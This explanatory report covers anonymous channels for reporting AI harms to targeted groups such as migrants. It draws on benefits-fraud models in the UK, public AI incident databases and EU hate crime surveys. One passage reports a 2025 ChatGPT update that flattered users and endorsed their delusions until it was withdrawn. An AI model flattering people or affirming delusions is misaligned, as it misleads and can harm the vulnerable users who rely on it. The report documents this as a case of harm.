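# Anonymous reporting of AI harms: how to build channels that targeted groups will use

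## What an anonymous harm report is, and where reports are lost

A harm report is a person's account of a specific bad experience with a specific system, which that person or someone close to them sends to a body that can record it. The report is anonymous if only the sender knows who sent it. For decades, aviation and medicine have collected reports from the people involved, but there is much less reporting of this kind for AI. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) proposed public channels that gather such accounts, look for patterns across them and act on those patterns. They knew of none in mainstream use for an AI system. Existing public catalogues of AI failures draw mainly on news stories.

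Suppose a benefits office uses a fraud-scoring model, a program that has learned from past cases to estimate how likely a claim is to be false. The model gives an honest migrant claimant a high score, and their payments stop. The claimant receives a letter that contains the word "checks" but nothing about a model. They could complain, but the complaint would go to the same government that decides who may stay in the country, and they are afraid it would draw attention to their residence status. So they borrow money for the rent and don't complain, and the office never learns that its model made a mistake.

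The case is invented, but much of it has a counterpart in the United Kingdom. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to pick out risky requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to its own fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the department found the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals to staff for a check, and that staff rejected referred requests from UK and non-UK nationals at the same rate. Honest non-UK nationals are still worse off, even with equal rejection rates. If a model refers one group twice as often and staff reject half of the referrals in each group, twice as large a share of the first group is checked and then approved.

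The fear of the immigration authorities has some basis too. In late 2025 the UK tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit for about 23,800 families because Home Office travel records suggested that they had emigrated. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that at least 13,700 of them had not. Some had booked flights and never boarded, and one family had turned back when a child had a seizure at the departure gate. The scheme matched one set of records against another, a simpler technique than scoring. The Home Office shared border data with HMRC, and claimants cannot see whether their benefits data is shared with the Home Office in return.

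The migrants in the example are a targeted group, meaning people whom others single out for harm because of who they are, or whom a system harms more often than it harms others. This can happen without anyone at the office intending it. *Sociotechnical Harms* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) defines harms from algorithmic systems as the "adverse lived experiences" that result when a system operates in the world, and cites a body of computing research finding that marginalised communities suffer them disproportionately.

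### Who knows the sender

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) study reporting in nine American industries and distinguish three kinds of report by who knows the sender's identity. In an open report, everyone who receives the information knows who sent it. In a confidential report, only certain trusted people know. In an anonymous report, only the sender knows. Wei and Heim also count "de-identified" reports as anonymous, but these are better treated as confidential, because a body that reads a name and later deletes it could have passed the name on first.

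Confidentiality only helps if the reporter trusts the people who will know their name. A promise from the benefits office would probably not reassure the claimant much, while the same promise from a migrants' charity might. Anonymity removes the need to trust anyone with a name, but it has drawbacks. Wei and Heim note that anonymous reports can be less reliable and difficult or impossible to follow up. The benefits office, for example, cannot restart a payment without knowing whose it is. They also write that the fear of being found out persists even in anonymous systems. That fear is often reasonable, because a date, a branch office and a nationality may be enough for a caseworker to recognise the case.

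### Six filters between a harm and a record

The claimant's silence is one of several points at which a report can be lost. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path into a public AI incident database as a funnel with six filters, all of which an event must pass.

Reports can first be lost at detection, because somebody must notice the harm. A household will easily notice a stopped payment, but it cannot tell from its own case that the model picks out migrants more often. Dai and colleagues cite research in which users were unsure whether an algorithm's behaviour counted as harm when they did not know how it had treated other people. Reports can next be lost at attribution, because somebody must recognise the harm as an AI failure. The claimant has a letter from an office and may well blame a caseworker or a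 missing form.

Then a record has to exist and survive, whether as a letter in a drawer or a log entry on the office's computers. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) point out in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that a developer may update or withdraw a model before anyone can examine the version that caused the trouble. Disclosure, the fourth filter, requires the record to reach someone who reports it. The worry about residence status keeps some people silent at this stage, as do other concerns that hate crime researchers know well.

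The last two filters are whether a database captures the report and whether the report falls within the database's scope. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, for example, builds its entries from news articles, so it misses a complaint that never leaves the benefits office's inbox. The OECD did include the child benefit case. Its entry, *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025), classes the scheme as an AI system because it automatically tracked and flagged people from their travel data. An editor with a narrower definition could have left it out. The number of entries is also a poor guide to the number of people harmed, because this one entry covers thousands of families.

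Mengesha and colleagues write that biases at these stages "compound multiplicatively". As an invented example, suppose the model wrongly stops payments to 1,000 citizens and 1,000 migrants, and each filter lets through 90% of the citizens' remaining cases and 75% of the migrants'.

| Cases left after | Citizens (90% pass each filter) | Migrants (75% pass each filter) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
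| Detection | 900 | 750 |
| Attribution | 810 | 563 |
| Recording | 729 | 422 |
| Disclosure | 656 | 316 |
| Capture | 590 | 237 |
| Scope | 531 | 178 |

The two groups were harmed equally, but the database holds three times as many cases from citizens. If the model had harmed 2,000 migrants, twice as many as citizens, the database would hold 356 of their cases, and a reader would still conclude that citizens were harmed more. Capture and scope may affect both groups equally, but the first four filters would still leave a gap of about two to one.

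Underreporting is the gap between the number of harms and the number of reports, and it arises in the first four filters. In the table, it is 344 for citizens and 684 for migrants. The reporting rate, the share of harmed people who report, is 66% for citizens and 32% for migrants. Some reports are then lost at capture and scope, after people have sent them.

A promise of anonymity mainly affects whether people disclose a harm. Even if it led every migrant with a record of the harm to report it, the final count would rise from 178 to 237, well short of the citizens' 531. The other losses need other remedies, such as a notice that a model was used in the decision, or a form that accepts "my payment stopped and I do not know why".

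A rising number of reports is also hard to interpret because, as Mengesha and colleagues warn, raw counts mix up how readily people report, how widely a system is used, and how often it does harm per use. If the office scored twice as many claims next year with the same model, it could expect twice as many reports.

### Why people cannot tell that a model was involved

Most of these filters also affect reports of crimes and drug side effects. AI differs most in attribution. Patients know that they took a pill, but people harmed by AI may not know that it was involved. Some AI harms are easier to attribute. In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that an update had made it flatter them and endorse their delusions. They posted their conversations online, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues, who describe the case, observe that the problem seemed to affect everyone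 and made for popular posts. Those users had also chosen the product and knew its name, whereas the benefits claimant did not choose the system and has no conversation to post.

Few people suspect that such models exist. In a survey of 3,513 UK residents, 93% had heard of driverless cars (Ada Lovelace Institute, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 2025), but only 18% had heard of AI being used in welfare assessments, the lowest figure for any use in the survey (NatCen, *How does public feel about artificial intelligence*). People who do suspect a model often have to guess. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) quotes a social media post by someone whose account a platform had closed over alleged cheating on a data-labelling task. They supposed that an AI tool had misread their eye movements, but emailing to explain this didn't help. They may be right, but the post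 doesn't contain enough evidence to tell.

Organisations can also dispute that the AI mattered. In *Mehrara v. Canada*, a visa case that Cen and colleagues discuss, the immigration department described its software, Chinook 3+, as merely a user interface that displayed applicants' information to officers. According to Cen and colleagues, the display could include a risk score from another algorithm, and officers could choose from ready-made reasons for refusal. The DWP similarly says of its own model that "real people always make the final call". Even if that is true, the score can still decide whose claim gets a second look. This matters for reporting channels because "did an AI do this?" often has no yes-or-no answer, and the person affected is the least able to give one.

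Proof is harder still. Cen and colleagues describe a "Catch-22" in court, in which claimants need evidence to justify a request for access to the system but need access to get that evidence. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the resolved cases, challengers without access to evidence won 1 of 11, while those with full or partial access won 101 of 109. The gap is too large to take at face value. Stewart writes that it almost certainly reflects selection, and the coding may have widened it. In borderline cases Stewart, the only coder, counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is easier for people with a strong case. Even so, it is hard to see how the claimant in the example would get any evidence.

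The DWP withheld information from 17 fields of its public record on the advances model, Trendall reports, on the ground that the details could help fraudsters. The IMA (2026), the UK watchdog for the rights of EU citizens, saw classified material and came away assured that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". This need not contradict the higher referral rate, because a model can respond to something correlated with being a migrant, such as a short history in the country's records. But the IMA cannot publish what it saw, so a claimant who doubts the assurance cannot check it.

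A channel that required proof of AI involvement would therefore turn away most of the people it exists for. It doesn't need that proof because it compares many accounts. Stewart describes how the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission showed that hiring software at the company iTutorGroup was filtering out older applicants. The evidence was a pattern across applicants, which no applicant could have seen from a single rejection. Likewise, the benefits office can learn little from one stopped payment, but forty accounts of stopped payments from recent migrants in a month would give it, or an outside body, a reason to open the files.

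### Three tests and a fourth question

Any reporting channel, whether it serves pilots, factory workers or benefit claimants, has to meet the same three tests. The people it is meant for have to trust it enough to use it. The reports have to be representative of the harm, which they aren't if some groups or kinds of harm drop out on the way. The channel also has to withstand abuse, such as flooding, in which people send false or irrelevant reports in bulk to make it useless or skew its results.

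The tests conflict over anonymity. The less a receiving body knows about its senders, the safer they are, but the harder it is to tell whether a hundred reports come from a hundred people or from one, and whether migrants are missing from the reports. A channel that requires a verified identity receives few fake reports, but perhaps also few from migrants.

The fourth question is what happens after a report arrives. Wei and Heim list four possible actions: sharing the information with trusted parties, publishing it, opening an investigation, and penalising the organisation responsible. They add that few systems both help an industry learn from its mistakes and hold companies to account, because the two aims tend to call for opposite designs. The person harmed sometimes gets very little. After the child benefit failure, HMRC brought back a check against payroll tax records and let claimants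 confirm their eligibility by telephone, according to *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, from the NAO, the UK's public spending watchdog. By April 2026 HMRC had also paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, or about £63 each, out of at least 13,700 families wrongly cut off.

The claimant in the example wants the payment back and would also like the model to stop doing this to others. An anonymous report can help with the second goal, but nobody can return the payment without knowing whose it is.

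## Public AI incident databases and the people missing from them

The claimant in the example could try reporting the case to a public database of AI failures. The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository accept submissions from anyone. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compiles its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor from news articles. All three require that somebody has already published the story.

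### How an entry gets in

To propose an entry to the AIID, a person fills in a web form that starts with the address of a published source, such as a news article or a court filing. Editors then decide whether the source describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors. Was there a specific event? Can they identify an AI system? Did the system help cause the harm, meaning that much the same harm would probably not have happened without it? Was there harm, or a near miss, beyond ordinary inconvenience? Does at least one source support the essentials?

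The stopped payment would do well on the first and fourth questions but fail on evidence, because the claimant's letter is not online. The claimant could post about it on social media and submit the link, but Atherton and McGregor rank first-hand posts last among four kinds of source, to be used when a post is the only direct evidence and an editor can preserve or corroborate it. The post would also have to establish that an AI system was involved, and the claimant does not know whether one was.

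Suppose a charity had good statistics showing that the model flagged migrants twice as often as citizens. The editors' guide classifies a study that reports a disparity without identifiable events as an "issue", the AIID's category for hazards and concerns that no qualifying event yet supports. These rules are defaults, and a journalist who traced a few of the affected families could turn the issue into an incident. But the harm to migrants as a group, being flagged more often, is still hard to record as an incident.

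AIAAIC works in a similar way. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, sent a test incident to each database and found that both rely on voluntary submissions, review entries before publishing them and offer no incentive to report. AIAAIC defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", so a harm the claimant keeps private is outside its scope.

The OECD monitor builds its entries from news articles, not submitted reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same event and tags the groups by topic. The monitor retrieves only the roughly 1,000 groups a day with an AI-related tag, such as machine learning or facial recognition. A small language model discards those that seem unrelated to AI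 harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents and hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm). Another model writes the summary from three articles, which the system picks partly by how highly their outlets rank in their own countries. The OECD gives two different averages for the number of entries added, 10 and 30 a day. A story about stopped benefits that mentioned "checks" but no algorithm would probably never reach the sorting stage.

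On 21 September 2026, the newest incident on the AI Incident Database (AIID)'s *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was number 1697. This number only roughly indicates the database's size, because editors sometimes merge entries. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged duplicates across all three databases and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. The AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 of these, so at least about 1,100 must have come from AIAAIC alone.

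| Database | How entries arrive | What a person can do without being named | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Anyone submits a published source and editors review it | Submit a source anonymously | About 1,700 incidents (September 2026) |
| AIAAIC | Anyone submits an incident and reviewers check it | Submit an incident; the public cannot see who sent it | 905 incidents (May 2024); at least 1,100 that the AIID lacks (September 2026) |
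| OECD monitor | Language models sort news articles | Nothing yet; the OECD is developing an open submission process | 6,129 incidents found in neither of the others (September 2026) |

Anonymous submission protects the person who submits a link, who is often not the person at risk. In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that an AI note-taker had put a false claim of illegal drug use into a patient's medical record. ABC quoted the patient by name, and the AIID's title for the incident includes the name. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to record a class of people, such as "elderly scam victims", instead of private individuals who are incidental to an event. But editors preserve the full text of each source, so a name in the article stays in the database.

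### Who sends entries, and who answers them

Anyone can submit an incident, but few people submit often. Agarwal and Nene found that four named individuals had submitted 320 of the 657 incidents in the AIID in May 2024, or about half, and anonymous submitters another 96 (15%). Their count does not distinguish anonymous submitters whom an AI system harmed from readers who pasted in a link and left out their name. AIAAIC publishes no comparable data.

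*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found a similar imbalance in the AIID, which by March 2025 held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports (the articles and documents attached to incidents). Most submitters had sent a single report, while a handful had sent hundreds, and the most prolific were current or former editors. Their interests and free time affect what the database contains. One of them told the researchers that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time. The researchers also suspect that having a small team of editors may explain the prominence of police technology such as ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire by sound.

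The articles come from a narrow set of outlets. The eight most common sources in Agarwal and Nene's data were all American or British: the Guardian, The Verge, the New York Times, the Washington Post, Wired, Vice, Reuters and the BBC. In AIAAIC, 47% of incidents concerned the United States alone and 2% concerned India. Since the AIID's reports come almost exclusively from English-language media, a story in a migrant community's newspaper would be unlikely to be included.

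CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "citizen reporting" for systems in which the public, journalists and watchdog organisations report incidents. It found only two such organisations that actively captured AI incidents. These are probably the AIID and AIAAIC, in which case journalists do most of this reporting.

Targeted groups appear in the records as subjects, but few of the accounts are ones they chose to submit themselves. *AI for All* (2024) classed 189 of 551 AIID incidents as related to diversity and inclusion, most often because of race, followed by gender. Richards and colleagues judged that 34% of incidents harmed people because of a protected characteristic or a vulnerability such as poverty or old age.

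The AIID has also sought accounts from the organisations responsible. In 2023 its editors began tagging official responses from the developers and users of AI systems. The database's *Introducing AI Incident Responses* gives the aim as building up knowledge of good safety practice. By March 2025 the editors had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues found that only five of these were official responses that an organisation had volunteered. The others recorded the reactions of victims, parents and legislators, or statements that journalists and regulators had obtained. One of the five was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages within a day of its launch. All five expressed an intention to learn, but none explained what the organisation would do differently.

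The researchers found only one response to harms that government bodies had caused to the public, the category that would include the benefits office. In that case, Detroit's police changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

AIAAIC's records seem to show far more responses. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues studied 1,060 of its incidents and found some communication from those responsible in 541, or 51%. Much of the difference probably comes from their definition, which included unofficial and prompted statements. Concrete remedies were much rarer, with compensation mentioned in 6% of incidents and a product or feature withdrawn in 4%. These small percentages are approximate because a language model coded the incidents. It was 87% accurate on actions in a test against human coders, so errors could noticeably change the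 figure for a rare outcome.

### What studies of the records can show

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. Two researchers independently coded each incident for the type of harm and the main failure behind it, then settled their disagreements. On a sample of 150, their initial agreement was good enough for tentative conclusions about harms (0.73, where 1 is perfect) and only just good enough for failures (0.67). The largest category was harm to a child's dignity or social identity, with 475 incidents, of which 316 involved sexualised depictions. Psychological harm was second, with 409.

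None of the 1,331 records contains a child's own account. Every account came from a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform. This affects which harms rank highest. Fake nude images that spread through a school can lead to a police investigation and a headline, whereas dependence on a chatbot develops in private and rarely produces an event that anyone could report. Jiao and colleagues therefore warn that their ranking shows which harms become public, not which are most common among children. They still cite the counts in support of the first three of their five policy priorities, which is in tension with that warning.

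Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia looked at people who belong to several groups at once. Their paper for the 2026 FAccT conference on fairness in computing, *Why AI harms can't be fixed one identity at a time*, draws on about 5,300 incident reports. Allmendinger and colleagues cite it for the finding that harms vary across identities such as age, race, gender and political identity. Researchers can find an overlap in incident reports only if it was written down. If a story about the benefits office calls the claimants migrants and omits that most are single mothers, a researcher coding the story later cannot recover that fact.

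Company disclosures could in principle fill some of the gaps in news coverage. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 18,229 filings from 328 such companies and used language models to sort the filings and the incidents into 24 types of risk. They could check filings from before and after the incident in 1,901 cases.

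In 950 of these incidents, half the total, the company did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident. Companies disclosed it both before and after in 845 incidents, only after in 99, and only before in 7. The companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents, under 2%. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The share of incidents missing from filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

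Even the half counted as covered is a generous figure, because a company gets credit for mentioning a type of risk in general terms. The study also starts from incidents already in a public database, so it cannot detect harms that companies and journalists both missed. Allmendinger and colleagues think the databases probably under-record harms to less visible groups. They had to drop 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents because none of the organisations they had linked to those incidents file with the SEC. An incident linked only to a government benefits office would be dropped for the same reason.

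### What people say when someone asks them

Surveys produce a far larger number. In the UK survey that found little awareness of AI in welfare assessments, two-thirds of respondents said they had experienced AI-generated harms such as false information, financial fraud and deepfakes, according to ITI's *What does the public really think about AI?* (2025), a summary from a professional body for translators. NatCen ran the survey in November 2024 for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, using its randomly recruited panel. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) gave particular attention to people whom surveys often underrepresent: those with low digital skills or low incomes, and Black and Asian people.

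Two-thirds of UK adults is more than 30 million people, and AIAAIC listed 59 incidents for the UK in May 2024. Dividing one figure by the other would not give a reporting rate, because the survey counts people while the databases count events, and a single event, such as a deepfake advertisement, can reach millions of people.

Surveys and the AIID also have different thresholds for harm. Someone who has come across false information might reasonably report harm in a survey, but the AIID's editors would usually reject a chatbot's wrong answer if nobody had relied on it.

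Respondents also decide for themselves whether AI was involved. Some will blame AI for an ordinary scam. Others, like the claimant, will not know it played a part, so the survey probably misses many harms of this kind, as the databases do.

To estimate a reporting rate, researchers would have to ask people about specific harms and whether they had reported them. The existing figures support only the weaker conclusion that far more people believe AI has harmed them than have reported to any of these databases.

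### A catalogue of events

The people who run the databases can reasonably reply to much of this that they set out to catalogue events, not to measure how common harm is. The AIID's founders modelled it on aviation accident databases, and its home page gives the aim as "indexing the collective history of harms or near harms". An engineer who wants to know whether a fraud model has ever wrongly cut off someone's income needs one well-documented case, and it matters little how typical that case is. For this purpose, requiring a public source is a strength because other people can check it. The OECD also describes its entries as a subset of all incidents and a "useful starting point".

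Richards and colleagues accept that the AIID has not worked as its founders hoped, because the news stories it collects rarely contain enough technical detail to help developers avoid the same mistakes. They argue that it is still valuable as a record of who answers for harm and who does not.

The reply is less convincing when officials use the databases to decide which risks matter most. When the OECD released a test version of its monitor, it promised "real-time evidence to support policy and regulatory decisions", especially about real risks and the types of system that cause them. A ministry that ranked risks by number of entries might put Tesla crashes, of which Richards and colleagues found 41 in the AIID, well above wrongly stopped benefits. That ranking would partly reflect how easily a reporter can learn of each event. A motorway crash with a fire engine has witnesses and a police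 report, while someone whose benefits were wrongly stopped would have to find a journalist and persuade them that a model was involved. The submission process the OECD is developing could help if it accepts accounts from people with no published story to link to.

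## Hate crime reporting in Europe: why most victims stay silent

For years, the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) has asked people who experience discrimination or hate crime whether they reported it. A hate crime is a criminal offence motivated by bias.

FRA's surveys cover three kinds of harm. Discrimination includes a landlord refusing to rent to someone or a public office treating them worse than others. Harassment includes insults, threats and offensive gestures, some of which are not crimes. Violence means physical attacks and, in the surveys of LGBTIQ people, sexual attacks. The benefits claimant whose payments stopped is most like the victims of discrimination.

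### How a survey finds what the police never hear about

Victim surveys can capture incidents that are missing from police records because nobody reported them. FRA asks a sample of people from affected groups whether anyone has attacked, harassed or discriminated against them because of who they are, usually in the past 12 months or five years. Those who answer yes describe one incident, normally the latest, and say whether they or anyone else reported it and, if not, why not. Somebody who is insulted by neighbours every week still describes only one incident, so the reporting rate reflects people's latest experiences rather than all incidents.

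FRA's *LGBTIQ equality at a crossroads* (2024) draws on answers from 100,577 people in 30 countries. Of the respondents who had suffered an attack, 18% reported the latest one, and 8% of those who had suffered harassment reported the latest incident. The 11% reporting rate given in press coverage is for discrimination. Of the respondents who had experienced discrimination in the previous year, 4,082 said that somebody had reported the latest incident and 36,147 said that nobody had, which gives a rate of 10%, or 11% after FRA weighted the answers.

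The table adds other groups and uses older figures from FRA's *Encouraging hate crime reporting* (2021) where newer ones are unavailable. Each percentage is the share of victims who reported an incident to any organisation.

| Group and year of survey | Respondents | Discrimination | Harassment | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTIQ people, 2023 | 100,577 in 30 countries | 11% | 8% | 18% |
| Muslims, 2021–22 | 9,604 in 13 countries | 6% | 12% | 30% |
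| Roma and Travellers, 2024 | Over 10,000 in 13 countries | 6% | – | – |
| Roma and Travellers, 2019 | 4,659 in 6 countries | – | 6% | 11% |
| Jews, 2018 | 16,395 in 12 countries | – | 19% | 49% |
| People of sub-Saharan African descent, 2016 | 5,803 in 12 countries | – | 14% | 35% |

*Jewish People's Experiences and Perceptions of Antisemitism* (2024) reports the results of a newer FRA survey of Jewish people. Almost 8,000 people answered it online between January and June 2023, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Jews in Europe still face high levels of antisemitism*. In the year before the survey, 96% of respondents had encountered antisemitism in some form, and FRA writes that "very few" victims report it.

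The LGBTIQ and Jewish samples are large but may not be representative. Respondents chose to fill in an online questionnaire, and people who do so may be more open about their identity than others. This could inflate the reporting rate. Among LGBTIQ victims of discrimination, 16% of those who were very open about their identity had reported it, compared with 7% of those who were never open.

The survey behind FRA's *Being Muslim in the EU* (2024) used face-to-face interviews in seven countries, online questionnaires in five and social media in the Netherlands. It was available in languages including Arabic, Somali and Tigrinya. It excluded people who had lived in the country for less than a year, who may know least about where to complain.

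Who asks the questions may also matter, because some people will probably tell a member of their own community things they would not tell a stranger. In Ireland, researchers from local Traveller and Roma groups interviewed 415 Travellers and 106 Roma for the 2024 survey, with support from Pavee Point, a Traveller and Roma organisation (Pavee Point, 2026).

Even when a victim reports a hate crime, officials may not record it as one. The European Jewish Congress' *FRA report finds that most EU countries lack reliable and comparable data* describes incidents that officials recorded without any reference to antisemitism, partly because they worried about data protection rules on storing a victim's religion or ethnicity. A later search of the records for antisemitic crimes will not find these incidents.

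### Who reports, and to whom

Most victims of violence in general do not go to the police either. In a 2019 survey of the general population, FRA found that 30% of victims had reported the latest attack to the police, whatever its motive. The rate was higher among people who considered themselves part of an ethnic minority (45%) than among others (28%), so minorities do not always report less. The difference may be because the attacks on them were more serious, but FRA has no firm explanation and calls for more detailed research.

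Reporting rates differ widely within groups. Half of the women of sub-Saharan African descent who had suffered racist violence reported it, compared with 23% of the men. Among Roma and Travellers in the 2019 survey, 97% of harassment victims born abroad had not reported it, compared with 85% of those born in the country. Yet in FRA's 2016 survey of immigrants and minorities, first-generation immigrants reported violence slightly more often than the children of immigrants (32% against 25%). Because being a migrant does not affect reporting in the same way everywhere, it is risky to use a single factor to correct for underreporting by migrants.

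Few reports reach the institutions that governments set up to receive them. Of the LGBTIQ people who reported discrimination, a third told someone at the place where it happened and 14% told their employer. Only 4% went to an equality body, a public institution that helps victims of discrimination. Since just 11% of victims reported at all, equality bodies heard from about 4 in every 1,000. For harassment of immigrants and minorities in 2016, the figure was 13 people out of 8,709.

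Publicity alone does not seem to solve this, because people can know that an institution exists and still not use it. In Poland, 94% of LGBTIQ respondents had heard of an equality body, but the reporting rate for discrimination was 5%, the lowest in the EU. In Italy, only 29% had heard of one, and the reporting rate was 16%, the second highest. The two countries also differ in many other ways.

The trend among Roma is consistent with this. FRA's *Rights of Roma and Travellers in 13 European countries* (2025) compares FRA's 2024 survey, which had a sample of over 10,000 (*Roma and Travellers in the EU*, 2025), with earlier ones. Between 2016 and 2024, the share of Roma who trusted the police rose from 37% to 49%, and the share who had heard of an equality body or similar institution rose from 29% to 46%. Over the same period, the reporting rate for discrimination fell from 16% to 6%, while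 the EU's target for 2030 is 30%. Some of the fall could be because the 2016 and 2024 averages cover partly different countries. But the rate fell in every country FRA could compare except North Macedonia, Serbia and Spain, where it did not change.

### Why victims stay silent, and what anonymity can change

Across FRA's surveys, the most common reason people gave for not reporting violence or harassment was that nothing would happen or change. The order of the other reasons depends on the group and the harm, and comparisons are rough because the questions varied. For instance, FRA asked Jewish respondents in 2018 only about not reporting to the police, but asked immigrants and minorities about not reporting to any organisation. Respondents could choose several reasons, so the percentages below do not add up to 100.

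| Reason for silence | Share of non-reporters who gave it | What anonymity can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing would change | 49% (LGBTIQ people, discrimination); 64% (Jews, violence) | Nothing, and it can make action less likely |
| It happens all the time or is too minor | 37% (LGBTIQ people, discrimination); 38% (immigrants and minorities, harassment) | Nothing |
| Reporting is too bureaucratic or slow | 36% (Jews, violence); 12% (immigrants and minorities, violence) | Little, unless the form also becomes shorter |
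| Distrust of the police | 34% (LGBTIQ people, violence); 25% (Jews, violence) | Spare the victim a hostile interview, but not a neglected report |
| Fear of reprisal | 22% (Jews, violence); 12% (immigrants and minorities, violence) | Remove it, if the details do not identify the victim |
| Fear over residence status | No percentage; FRA names it as a barrier for asylum seekers, refugees and irregular migrants | Remove it, on the same condition |

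Victims have reason to expect little from reporting. FRA found that 69% of LGBTIQ people who had reported violence to the police were dissatisfied with how officers handled it. In the 2016 survey, 81% of Muslims who had reported a physical assault were dissatisfied. Almost half of Muslim victims of racist harassment in the latest survey thought nothing would happen if they went to the authorities, according to The Brussels Times' *Worrying surge in discrimination against Muslims in Europe*.

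Distrust often follows a bad experience. In 2016, immigrants trusted the police more than the general population did. FRA's immigrant and minority respondents rated their trust at an average of 6.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, but victims of bias-motivated crime rated theirs at 4.3. A reporting channel therefore has to win over people who trust the authorities less than the rest of their community does. Among victims of racist violence with a sub-Saharan African background, 11% said that the latest attacker was a police officer or border guard, and most people attacked by an officer told nobody.

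Anonymity helps most when victims stay silent to avoid revealing that they belong to a targeted group. Among LGBTIQ people who had not reported discrimination, 26% did not want to reveal that they were LGBTIQ. If an anonymous channel persuaded all of them to report, the reporting rate would rise from 11% to about 34%, since 26% of the 89% who had not reported is 23 percentage points. About two-thirds of victims would still not report. This estimate is generous, because many of the 26% probably had other reasons for staying silent as well.

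The largest group of victims who don't report expect that nothing would happen if they did, and reporting anonymously can make that more likely. In Latvia, the police can record an anonymous hate crime report and use it to assess risks, but they are less likely to open criminal proceedings when they don't know who the victim is. An organization that wants anonymous reports has to explain what they can achieve besides criminal proceedings, such as a patrol at a particular bus stop, and then show that it happened.

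Other victims stay silent because "it happens all the time." A person who hears insults every day has little reason to spend an hour reporting one of them. But a channel can count repeated minor incidents if reporting each one takes a minute. With an AI system, a claimant who has faced three unexplained checks in a year may regard the latest as routine, even though the office would learn more from a report of it than from a report of an isolated check.

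### Reporting through a community group

Third-party reporting lets victims who will not contact the police report to someone else. In Britain, the idea gained support from the Macpherson inquiry into the police investigation of the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager. In 1999 the inquiry recommended that people be able to report racist incidents 24 hours a day and at places other than police stations.

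FRA describes how such a report reaches the police. The victim or a witness goes to a centre, which may be in a library, housing association, medical centre or place of worship, or contacts a specialist charity by telephone or online. Staff write down where the incident took place, what happened and why the victim thinks prejudice was the motive. The centre can then send this information to the police, and can remove details that would identify the victim. The police may investigate or, if they have too little to investigate, use the report to spot a pattern.

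FRA calls a report anonymous if the police do not learn the victim's identity, but if a charity has the victim's name, the report is confidential rather than anonymous. The charity can then ask the victim questions for the police, such as whether the attacker wore a uniform. A victim who later decides to press charges can do so through someone they already know.

FRA argues that alternative channels can "significantly increase" the likelihood that victims report. The European directive and international guidance it cites show that policymakers accept the idea, but not how much these channels increase reporting. The agency's surveys give some reason for caution, because a reporting centre can do little for people who have never heard of it. Almost no immigrant or minority victims in 2016 had contacted a victim support organisation, and only 27% of Muslims in the latest survey knew of any organisation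 that helps people who face discrimination.

Specialist organisations with roots in a community seem to do better. Apparently about a fifth of the Jewish victims who reported harassment in 2018 went to a Jewish organisation that specialises in security or in combating antisemitism, the highest use of community organisations in any of FRA's surveys. In the 2023 survey, 18% of the LGBTIQ people who reported an attack told an LGBTI organisation, although 63% told the police. Paying an organisation that people already use may be more effective than putting a sign in a library.

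Reports made to charities can also fail to reach the police. National officials told FRA that some charities and police forces did not trust each other, defined incidents differently or lacked trained staff. When FRA collected its information, Austria, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain did not accept third-party reports on a victim's behalf. Fewer than half of EU countries allowed anonymous reports of hate crime. Where the law gives the police no authority to record such a report, a charity may collect one and have nobody to send it to.

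British police forces also offer online forms, which don't need a building or staff. But anyone with a grievance can use them, as Scotland's police found when online reports surged in April 2024.

### Keeping immigration officials out

A migrant without secure status may not report a hate crime, even to a sympathetic charity, if the report could end up with immigration officials. Some cities and countries therefore have a rule, often called a firewall, that bars the police or another public service from asking victims about their immigration status, or from passing on what they learn.

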